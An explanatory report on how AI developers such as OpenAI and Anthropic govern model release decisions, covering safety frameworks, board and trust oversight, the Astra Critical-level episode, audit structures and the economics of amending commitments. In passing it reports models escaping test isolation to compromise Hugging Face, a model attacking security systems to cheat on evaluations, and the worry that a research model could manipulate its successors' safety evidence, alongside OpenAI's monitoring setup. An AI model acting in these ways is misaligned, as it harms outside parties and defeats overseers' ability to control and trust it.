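# Internal Governance of AI Developers: What Limits a Company's Own Decisions to Release Its Models

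## Who decides on a release, and what could bind them?

The internal governance of an AI developer consists of the offices, procedures and written rules through which the company decides what to do with its models. The most important of these decisions is whether to release a new model. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Someone then has to judge whether the model's safeguards are good enough. Laws now govern part of this process, but the companies wrote many of the rules that apply when they decide on a release. How much those rules can achieve depends on who holds power inside the company.

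### How authority runs in a corporation

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect a board of directors, which has legal authority over the company. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the other officers manage the staff, including the teams that train, test and release models.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. The State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) provides otherwise. The phrase "under the direction of" allows a board to let officers make a decision and only supervise them. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching texts, says that stockholders have no right to manage daily operations, and the State of Delaware's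 *The Delaware Way* adds only that some major transactions need their consent. Under these rules, releasing a model seems to be an ordinary business decision, however large its effects on people outside the company. The directors who oversee it owe the corporation and its stockholders legal duties of care and loyalty, known as fiduciary duties.

Anthropic and OpenAI both depart from the standard pattern in how their directors are chosen. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders control the vote on the other three. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, although it holds only 26% of the equity. Both companies are public benefit corporations,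 whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the stockholders' returns.

None of this settles who approves a particular model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board. The companies assign these decisions in their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives all final decisions to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives them jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who carries out the policy. At both companies, the chief executive is responsible for commercial results and also has a final say on safety.

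### What a safety framework contains

These two policies are safety frameworks, written statements of which model capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what safeguards they call for. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it brings a new kind of danger. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

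Anthropic's current policy relies less on fixed lists of controls. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report in which it describes the dangers of its models and argues that the benefits justify them. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework".

### Internal use is a deployment too

Deploying a model means making it available for use, either externally, to the public or customers, or internally, to the developer's own staff and systems. Internal deployment is easily overlooked as a form of release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and it found that governance of this stage appears to be absent.

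The dangers of internal use differ somewhat from those of a public launch. Anthropic notes that a model that does much of a developer's research could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. Harm can also reach outsiders before any launch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it. This was testing rather than deployment, but it shows that a rule covering only public release would apply too late.

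Existing frameworks cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. It requires protection against a model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal deployment if the model is at the High level in cybersecurity. But for a model at the High level in biology, the safeguards against misuse are due only before external deployment, so staff could use the model without them while the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analyzed publicly. The model may already be in use by then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets Californian and European law, covers internal use only "in some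 cases".

Outsiders have little means of checking any of this. A public launch at least reveals that a model exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper, argues that internal deployment gives no such signal, and that outsiders cannot reliably determine which systems a company is using or whether it follows its stated safety protocols.

### Why a company's own rule may not hold

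The body that applies a safety rule can often amend or reinterpret it, and if its members refuse, someone may replace them with people who will. Here, a commitment is binding if its maker cannot set it aside alone, or can do so only by incurring a penalty that someone else imposes. Many safety commitments do not clearly meet this definition.

Amendment is the most visible route. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot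 commit to following" unilaterally. Its stated reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but Anthropic was judging its own argument for changing the policy. Four more versions followed by July, and not all of them loosened the rules. The April 29 update gave the LTBT power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

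Outsiders have a harder time seeing how a company interprets its framework. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed the company to pause at that point, and this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while some Astra training continued under stricter security. It is debatable whether this met the framework's commitment to "halt further development", since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judges when it has. OpenAI had also expected to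 update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting it on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model on September 3.

 

The delays were costly, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards during them, so it would be unfair to say the rule failed. But at each step, OpenAI both wanted to release the model and judged whether its own rule allowed the release.

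A company can replace the people who check its decisions instead of changing its written rules. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the staff group that assesses risks, and members serve one-year terms. Board members can be replaced too. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review, Stokel-Walker notes, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, so the episode did not test a safety rule. But it showed that a board with the legal power to dismiss an executive may not be able to make the dismissal last.

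### Advice, consultation, approval and veto

One remedy is to give a second body a role in the decision. How much this limits the original decision-maker depends on what that role is.

| Power | What it requires | If the second body objects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The second body gives its opinion | The decider may go ahead | The SAG recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership may reject the recommendation |
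| Duty to consult | The decider must ask first | The decider may go ahead | Anthropic's board changes the scaling policy "in consultation with the LTBT" |
| Approval | The decider must obtain a yes | The decision fails | Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both approve certain Risk Reports |
| Veto | Nothing, unless the second body steps in | The decision stops | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, as Stokel-Walker reports |

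Advice can be a very weak constraint. OpenAI's leadership may decide without the SAG's participation, and the framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". A duty to consult at least requires a conversation before the decision. Notice after the fact is weaker still. For an ordinary Risk Report, Anthropic's chief executive and RSO decide and then inform the board and the trustees.

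Approval and veto powers both let a second body stop a decision. If the body's approval is required, the decision cannot go ahead while the body is absent or undecided, whereas a veto stops a decision only if the body uses it. A veto is therefore of little use to a committee that hears of a release too late or hesitates to use its power.

The approval requirement also has a weak point in the condition that triggers it. Anthropic requires approval when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger beyond what other developers' models already pose. Someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves judgment calls about its own interpretation to the RSO, one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final.

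### Five questions to ask of any commitment

Five questions bring out how far a safety commitment binds the company that made it.

1. **Who decides?** This means the person who can say yes on the day, and anyone whose approval that person needs.
2. **Who can change the rule?** Interpretation and exceptions count as well as formal amendment. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision, for example by requiring a second body's consent.
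3. **Who can remove the decider?** An official who can lose the job for saying no has less independence than the title implies.
4. **Who learns of a breach?** Nobody can act on a violation that stays hidden.
5. **Who can enforce the rule?** Knowing of a breach does not by itself give anyone the power to stop it.

Tarn, a hypothetical AI developer, has promised in a published policy to withhold a new model until a filter that blocks help with biological weapons passes a specified test. The filter fails the test, and three weeks later a rival releases a model with similar abilities and a weaker filter. Tarn's customers begin to leave, and its chief executive wants to launch.

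The safety team advises against releasing the model, but the chief executive makes the decision. Because the team can only advise, its objection does not stop the launch.

The promise still blocks the release, so it matters who can change it. If the chief executive can, the promise lasts only until keeping it becomes expensive. If the board must agree, the chief executive has to persuade directors who will hear the same news about customers. The chief executive will probably argue that the marginal risk is small, because dangerous help is already available from the rival and holding back would protect almost nobody. This argument has some merit, but a second source may still add to the danger by reaching more users or failing in different ways. And if every developer reasons this way, protections will fall toward those of the least careful developer.

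Real frameworks cover this situation. OpenAI's allows it to lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If Tarn's policy had such a clause, Tarn might launch without breaking the policy, though Tarn itself would judge whether it met the conditions. Under a rule like Anthropic's, if Tarn relied heavily on the rival's release, it would have to send the Risk Report to its board and a body of outside trustees for approval.

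Tarn's board can remove the chief executive for launching too early or for refusing to launch. Which is more likely depends a good deal on who elects the directors and what they want.

The public would see the launch and could reread the promise, but it would not learn of the failed test unless Tarn published the result or an employee disclosed it. If Tarn gave only its own engineers access to the model, outsiders might see nothing. If the company amended its policy first, there would be no breach to report.

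Tarn's board can enforce the promise by ordering the model's withdrawal, but the board may be the body that approved the launch. A regulator or a court would need a legal basis to intervene, such as a statute or an agreement that makes the promise legally binding. Without one, critics can embarrass Tarn and customers can leave, but neither can force it to withhold the model.

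## How does a release decision pass through internal review?

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask specialists for a written assessment before the chief executive decides. OpenAI's specialists assess each model individually before its release. Anthropic's main assessment covers many models at once and is scheduled separately from launches, so a model can launch between assessments. The timing affects who can object before the model's public release.

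### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

A planned deployment goes through the Preparedness Framework if it could plausibly reach a danger threshold that OpenAI has not already dealt with. OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model meant for the public and to major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles unclear cases.

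Staff begin with automated tests. For each test, they choose in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the High or Critical level. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get out of it. They still treat the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

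The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attempt by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI wants "holistic judgment" here, so a high score alone does not determine the finding. This is reasonable when tests can mislead, but it gives the SAG considerable discretion.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that it works, and the risk that remains. They consider harm from malicious users and from the model acting on its own. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose an alternative, such as a release under different conditions. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already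 create. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and go ahead. The same person controls the resources for building safeguards. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decision and reasoning, even if an executive overrules it. Employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

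No step in this process requires the board's agreement. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports or review decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, adds that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The directors may intervene before or after a launch.

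The standard everyone applies is also rather loose. According to the same update, the original framework allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if it scored "medium" risk or below with its safeguards in place. The April 2025 version dropped that cap and requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had a technical reason for the change. It had been measuring safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, and it came to regard that method as flawed. But the new framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises its structure as more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems largely right, since filters that stop 90% and 99% of attacks could both pass as sufficient,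 and the framework gives the SAG no threshold for deciding which to accept.

The Frontier Governance Framework, a legal compliance document that OpenAI (2026) published on May 28, adds a second written process and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. It sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For models it covers, OpenAI must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that conclusion. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification "as available and appropriate", so the new framework does not give the group a veto either.

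### Astra reaches a level with no safeguards specified

The 2025 framework describes safeguards and security controls for models at the High level but specifies none for the Critical level. Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had specified any.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
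| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused some work on Astra |
| August 18 | Promised to revise the framework, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run it had held back |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was Critical, but it acted because it could not show otherwise, which is a cautious reading of its own rule. It also told the US government about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)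 reports that a White House official described this as voluntary.

It is less clear how much work stopped. OpenAI tightened its security controls for the model, for example by isolating test environments and restricting network access, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. It then paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety work into the secure environments first.

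If these new controls counted as the safeguards needed to end the framework's required halt, OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged within days that some of its own work met it. The two-week training pause is also weaker evidence that the framework works, because OpenAI later said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and served to harden the training systems. Astra was not involved in that incident. A visible accident seems to have at least partly prompted the pause, which a threshold was supposed to trigger.

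The incident also revealed a problem that a careful reading of the framework would not have solved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A group like the SAG depends on other people to judge which models and activities deserve attention. If they underestimate a model early on, the formal review may start too late.

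OpenAI's new monitoring uses automated detectors to check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems for investigation. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is stricter than "sufficiently minimize" because it sets a deadline and favors pausing when staff are unsure. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

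By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra's abilities. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also found a way to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. This result fits the Critical definition well, which covers attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

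The evidence about safeguards is harder to assess. In tests designed to get around the models' training, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Despite these large improvements, about one prohibited request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI was relying on other protections as well, including separate detection systems and tighter limits on who could use the strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it announced that they were sufficient.

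OpenAI said that protections at this level must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model for serious cyberattacks and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, but it gave no threshold for meeting either requirement. It kept the fuller test results for the system card, a technical report that it planned to publish at launch. When Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered the designation, the company would not give a release date. OpenAI released the model two days later, which left outsiders almost no time to question the decision.

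It is also hard to tell who made the decision. OpenAI's posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 describe what "we" concluded, without mentioning the SAG, the SSC or the board. The SAG may have recommended the release, whether enthusiastically or reluctantly, and the directors may have examined it closely, but the public account doesn't establish any of this.

OpenAI delayed Astra while its main rival, Anthropic, was not slowing down. Days before the August 18 announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The framework therefore had enough force to make OpenAI delay a valuable product over an uncertain test result, but it gave much less guidance on when the delay should end.

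OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite. On September 1, it was still linking to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom listed no new Preparedness Framework among its items from October 7 to November 9. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on November 18, covers safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment. So OpenAI released its first Critical model under a framework it had already called incomplete for such models, and it seems to have kept that framework for at least two months afterward.

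Any revision to the document will go through the same process as a release. The SAG reviews the proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

In its February 2025 update, OpenAI gave a preparedness team much of the work of producing the evidence the SAG reviews. The team identified and measured dangerous capabilities and forecast new ones. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

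OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts agree that senior staff are responsible for separate areas of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree on whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain has that view.

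Specialists who work closely with the people building a model may learn of problems sooner, but may also find it harder to give bad news to colleagues who are trying to launch it. Some dangers also span several subjects. According to OpenAI's own framework, a model that is good at hacking could disable the monitoring that protects against every other risk. Someone therefore has to put the separate findings together before the SAG meets. Whether Jain's group has the time and authority to do that matters more than whether it keeps the old name.

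### Anthropic's Risk Reports

At Anthropic, the main document is the Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, its own experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic says it will usually also ask trusted outsiders for comments.

The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO for approval. When they inform the board and the LTBT of their decision, they must include the report and the internal feedback. This is useful because an employee's criticism of the analysis reaches the directors and trustees even if the chief executive disagrees with it. OpenAI's framework gives the SSC the right to ask for such material, but does not clearly require anyone to send it.

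Anthropic's process is less closely tied to releases than OpenAI's. Anthropic states that Risk Reports will not accompany each new model. If it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model. But the policy applies the sequence of drafting, criticism, approval and notice to Risk Reports, not to these single-model analyses. The RSO approves "relevant" deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly, so they may well hear about an important model before its release. Still, Anthropic could release a new model publicly without sending the board a new Risk Report.

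If Anthropic began using a significantly riskier model between two reports, and only its staff use that model, the policy requires the next report to explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The company could learn from this, but the chief executive and RSO will be approving a report on a decision that was probably their own.

The policy requires the board and the trustees to approve a report when marginal risk analysis plays a major role. It also sets requirements for any report that relies even "partly" on such analysis when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to encourage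 regulation.

The difference between "partly" and "a major role" leaves some room for judgment. Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model that poses a serious risk in absolute terms, both because the revenue and access would support its safety research and because two rivals already offer something similar. On these same facts, the chief executive and RSO can approve the report themselves if they regard the research benefit as the main reason, but they need the consent of the board and the LTBT if they regard the rivals' models as a main reason.

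Anthropic also applies a different test from OpenAI, judging whether the benefits justify the remaining risks rather than whether safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's test makes more explicit what a company actually weighs when it releases a dangerous product. It is also easier to pass, because a developer that believes in its mission will usually see large benefits in carrying on.

### Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

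*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists internal and external oversight as a common feature of these policies but notes that each policy takes its own approach. The 2025 editions of three other frameworks are less specific than OpenAI's and Anthropic's about who makes the final decision.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to naming who decides. Staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance program, who make the final decision or delegate it. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* leaves approval to a "leadership team", which can also demand more testing or stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the safety argument before a model that has reached a critical capability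 level becomes generally available, but that wording does not identify who decides.

In all three, management or a body inside the company makes the decision. A vague description makes it harder to establish who accepted the risk if something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic at least make clear that their chief executives are answerable.

### A review that Microsoft skipped

Even a firm approval requirement works only if people wait for the approval. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review major releases of OpenAI's technology. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's prior approval.

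In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times about the unreviewed tests in India, which he had heard about from colleagues. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. Microsoft later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the skipped review when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

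The tests seem to have been small, and there is no sign that they caused serious harm, but they show that a company can bypass internal review. The joint board formally had more power than the SAG has today, since a release needed its approval. Yet Microsoft was able to run the model without that approval, and there was no reliable procedure for informing OpenAI's directors. Until the later admission, the public record consisted of one former employee's secondhand account and Microsoft's flat denial.

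### Three lines of defense

Banks and insurers have long faced the same problem, since employees who earn money by taking risks are poorly placed to judge them. Many use a system called the three lines of defense. In a bank, the loan officers are responsible for the risks of the loans they make. A separate risk department sets limits and challenges the officers' decisions. Internal auditors then check whether the officers and the risk department are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors rather than the chief executive.

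Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies adopt this structure. Researchers and product teams would correspond to the loan officers, and safety, risk and compliance staff to the risk department. Schuett expects it to expose risks that nobody is covering and to help the board supervise management.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett focuses on auditors who report directly to the board. Directors get most of their information from executives. These auditors can tell them if a safeguard has been documented but not implemented, or if staff routinely skip a review. Employees could also bring concerns to the auditors without going through their managers. Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that might not be enough, since dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly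 and are hard to measure.

These checks may not work well, because few auditors know how to test an advanced AI model, and those who do may prefer to work on building them. A well-documented process can also give directors too much confidence. After the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had failed to prevent disasters at banks, partly because the lines had blurred and the people who brought in revenue dominated those meant to check them. Both problems could easily arise at an AI company racing to release its next model.

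OpenAI has people in the first two roles. Its research and product teams build and launch models, while the SAG and the safety staff assess the risks. But the framework describes the SAG as a group of "OpenAI leaders" from across the company, so some members may also run teams that want the launch. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and can ignore their advice. The framework provides for outside audits of security controls and lets any employee report a suspected violation, but it does not assign an internal auditor to check whether the SAG's process works. The SSC can investigate for itself, but its members are directors with limited time, so they need someone else to gather the evidence.

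Anthropic's RSO resembles the head of a bank's risk department but also shares in the final decision. This gives a safety official real authority over releases, which the chair of the SAG does not have. The RSO also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. An RSO who approves a bad decision may therefore be the person best placed to argue that it complied with the policy. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report violations to another executive who does not report to the RSO, and by sending complaints about the RSO to at least one director.

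Anthropic comes closer to having an auditor as well. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside organization to check whether it followed the main procedures. Anthropic limits the outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find, for instance, that the chief executive approved a Risk Report without sending it to the trustees, but would not assess whether the report was right about the danger. The policy does not require either review to be independent of management or to go directly to the board.

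In August 2026, an internal auditor at OpenAI could have asked whether the SAG received a full Safeguards Report on Astra before September 1, and what the SAG recommended. The auditor could also have asked which workloads continued after August 7, whether anyone had checked that they met the new controls, and why staff had left the model that attacked Hugging Face unmonitored. The auditor could not have blocked the release, but could have given the directors answers independently of the executives who wanted to launch, while the directors still had time to act.

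## Can a company be held to a policy it may rewrite?

Reviewers and auditors check a decision against the policy in force when it is made, so a company can make a release compliant by first rewriting the rule it would have broken. The temptation to do this tends to grow over time. A developer that promises to hold back some future model gives up almost nothing, because the model does not exist yet, and the promise may win over recruits, customers and regulators. Once the model is ready to sell, keeping the promise costs the developer money.

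Anthropic's financial stakes have grown since it first promised to pause. Investors valued the company at around $4 billion at the time, according to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let G be its gain from releasing a model before the promised safeguards are ready. Let p be the chance that someone punishes it for breaking the promise, and L its loss if they do. Let A be the cost of amending the policy so that the release no longer breaks it. On average, a breach costs pL. The company keeps its promise only if a breach and an amendment would each cost more than it stands to gain:

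G < pL and G < A

Tarn, the hypothetical developer whose biological-weapons filter failed its test, could gain $500 million by launching now, but punishment would cost it $2 billion. The table shows Tarn's most profitable choice for two invented chances of punishment and two invented costs of amending its policy.

| Chance of punishment (p) | Average cost of a breach (pL) | Cost of amending (A) | Most profitable choice | Net gain |
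|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $400 million | $800 million | Break the promise | $100 million |
| 0.3 | $600 million | $800 million | Keep the promise | None |
| 0.2 | $400 million | $50 million | Amend, then launch | $450 million |
| 0.3 | $600 million | $50 million | Amend, then launch | $450 million |

When amending is costly, Tarn's decision depends on the chance of punishment, and Tarn breaks even when that chance is 25%. The chance makes no difference if amending is cheap, because even if a regulator caught every breach, Tarn would pay $50 million to amend the policy and never commit one. Developers could avoid a statute that fines them for breaking their own policies by amending those policies first, unless the statute also made the policies harder to weaken.

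Real companies can only guess at these quantities. The difficulty of amending a policy depends partly on how hard it is to persuade directors, how much public criticism follows, and how many staff resign. An amendment looks like maintenance a year before the relevant model but like evasion a week before, so a company that expects a conflict with its policy does better to amend early. It may also be able to reinterpret the rule, which would meet even less resistance.

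The inequality leaves out conscience, though many people at these companies believe in their safety rules. It also treats G as fixed, but a company can shrink it. If the safeguards are nearly ready, launching without them gains very little. So a promise may do some good by getting the company to build safeguards early, even if the company would have broken it rather than accept a long delay.

### Anthropic's rules, from 2023 to 2025

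Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case because the company keeps old versions of the policy online and describes the changes. Under the current version, 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). Anthropic promises to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it can announce a change and rely on it the same day.

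The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. But GovAI notes that the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

The October 2024 version kept the commitment but relaxed some of the details. The original required tests every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) discloses this lapse and a few others on its policy page, and judges that they posed minimal risk. The new version lengthened the interval to six months because the old schedule had led to rushed tests. That is a sensible reason, and three days hardly matter, but the company was able to extend a deadline it had missed without needing anyone outside to agree.

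In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. It had concluded that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups.

The change of May 14, 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic was preparing to apply ASL-3, a package of safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Part of the package protects a model's weights from theft. The policy already didn't require this protection to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic amended a footnote to extend that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

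Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards on almost any request, a more likely way for them to get one than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This seems fairly reasonable, although a thief who published the weights would also give everyone an unguarded model.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, recalls that some Anthropic staff had read the standard more strictly and thought it covered technical employees with authorized access to the weights. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers meeting that stricter standard unrealistic in the time the company had. Under that reading, Anthropic would probably have had to delay the model or break its policy. The amendment may have been justified, but because of its timing, outsiders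 cannot tell whether Anthropic was correcting the policy or retreating from it.

### The argument against pausing alone

Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved the most demanding future ones, such as security against state-backed attackers, into its recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

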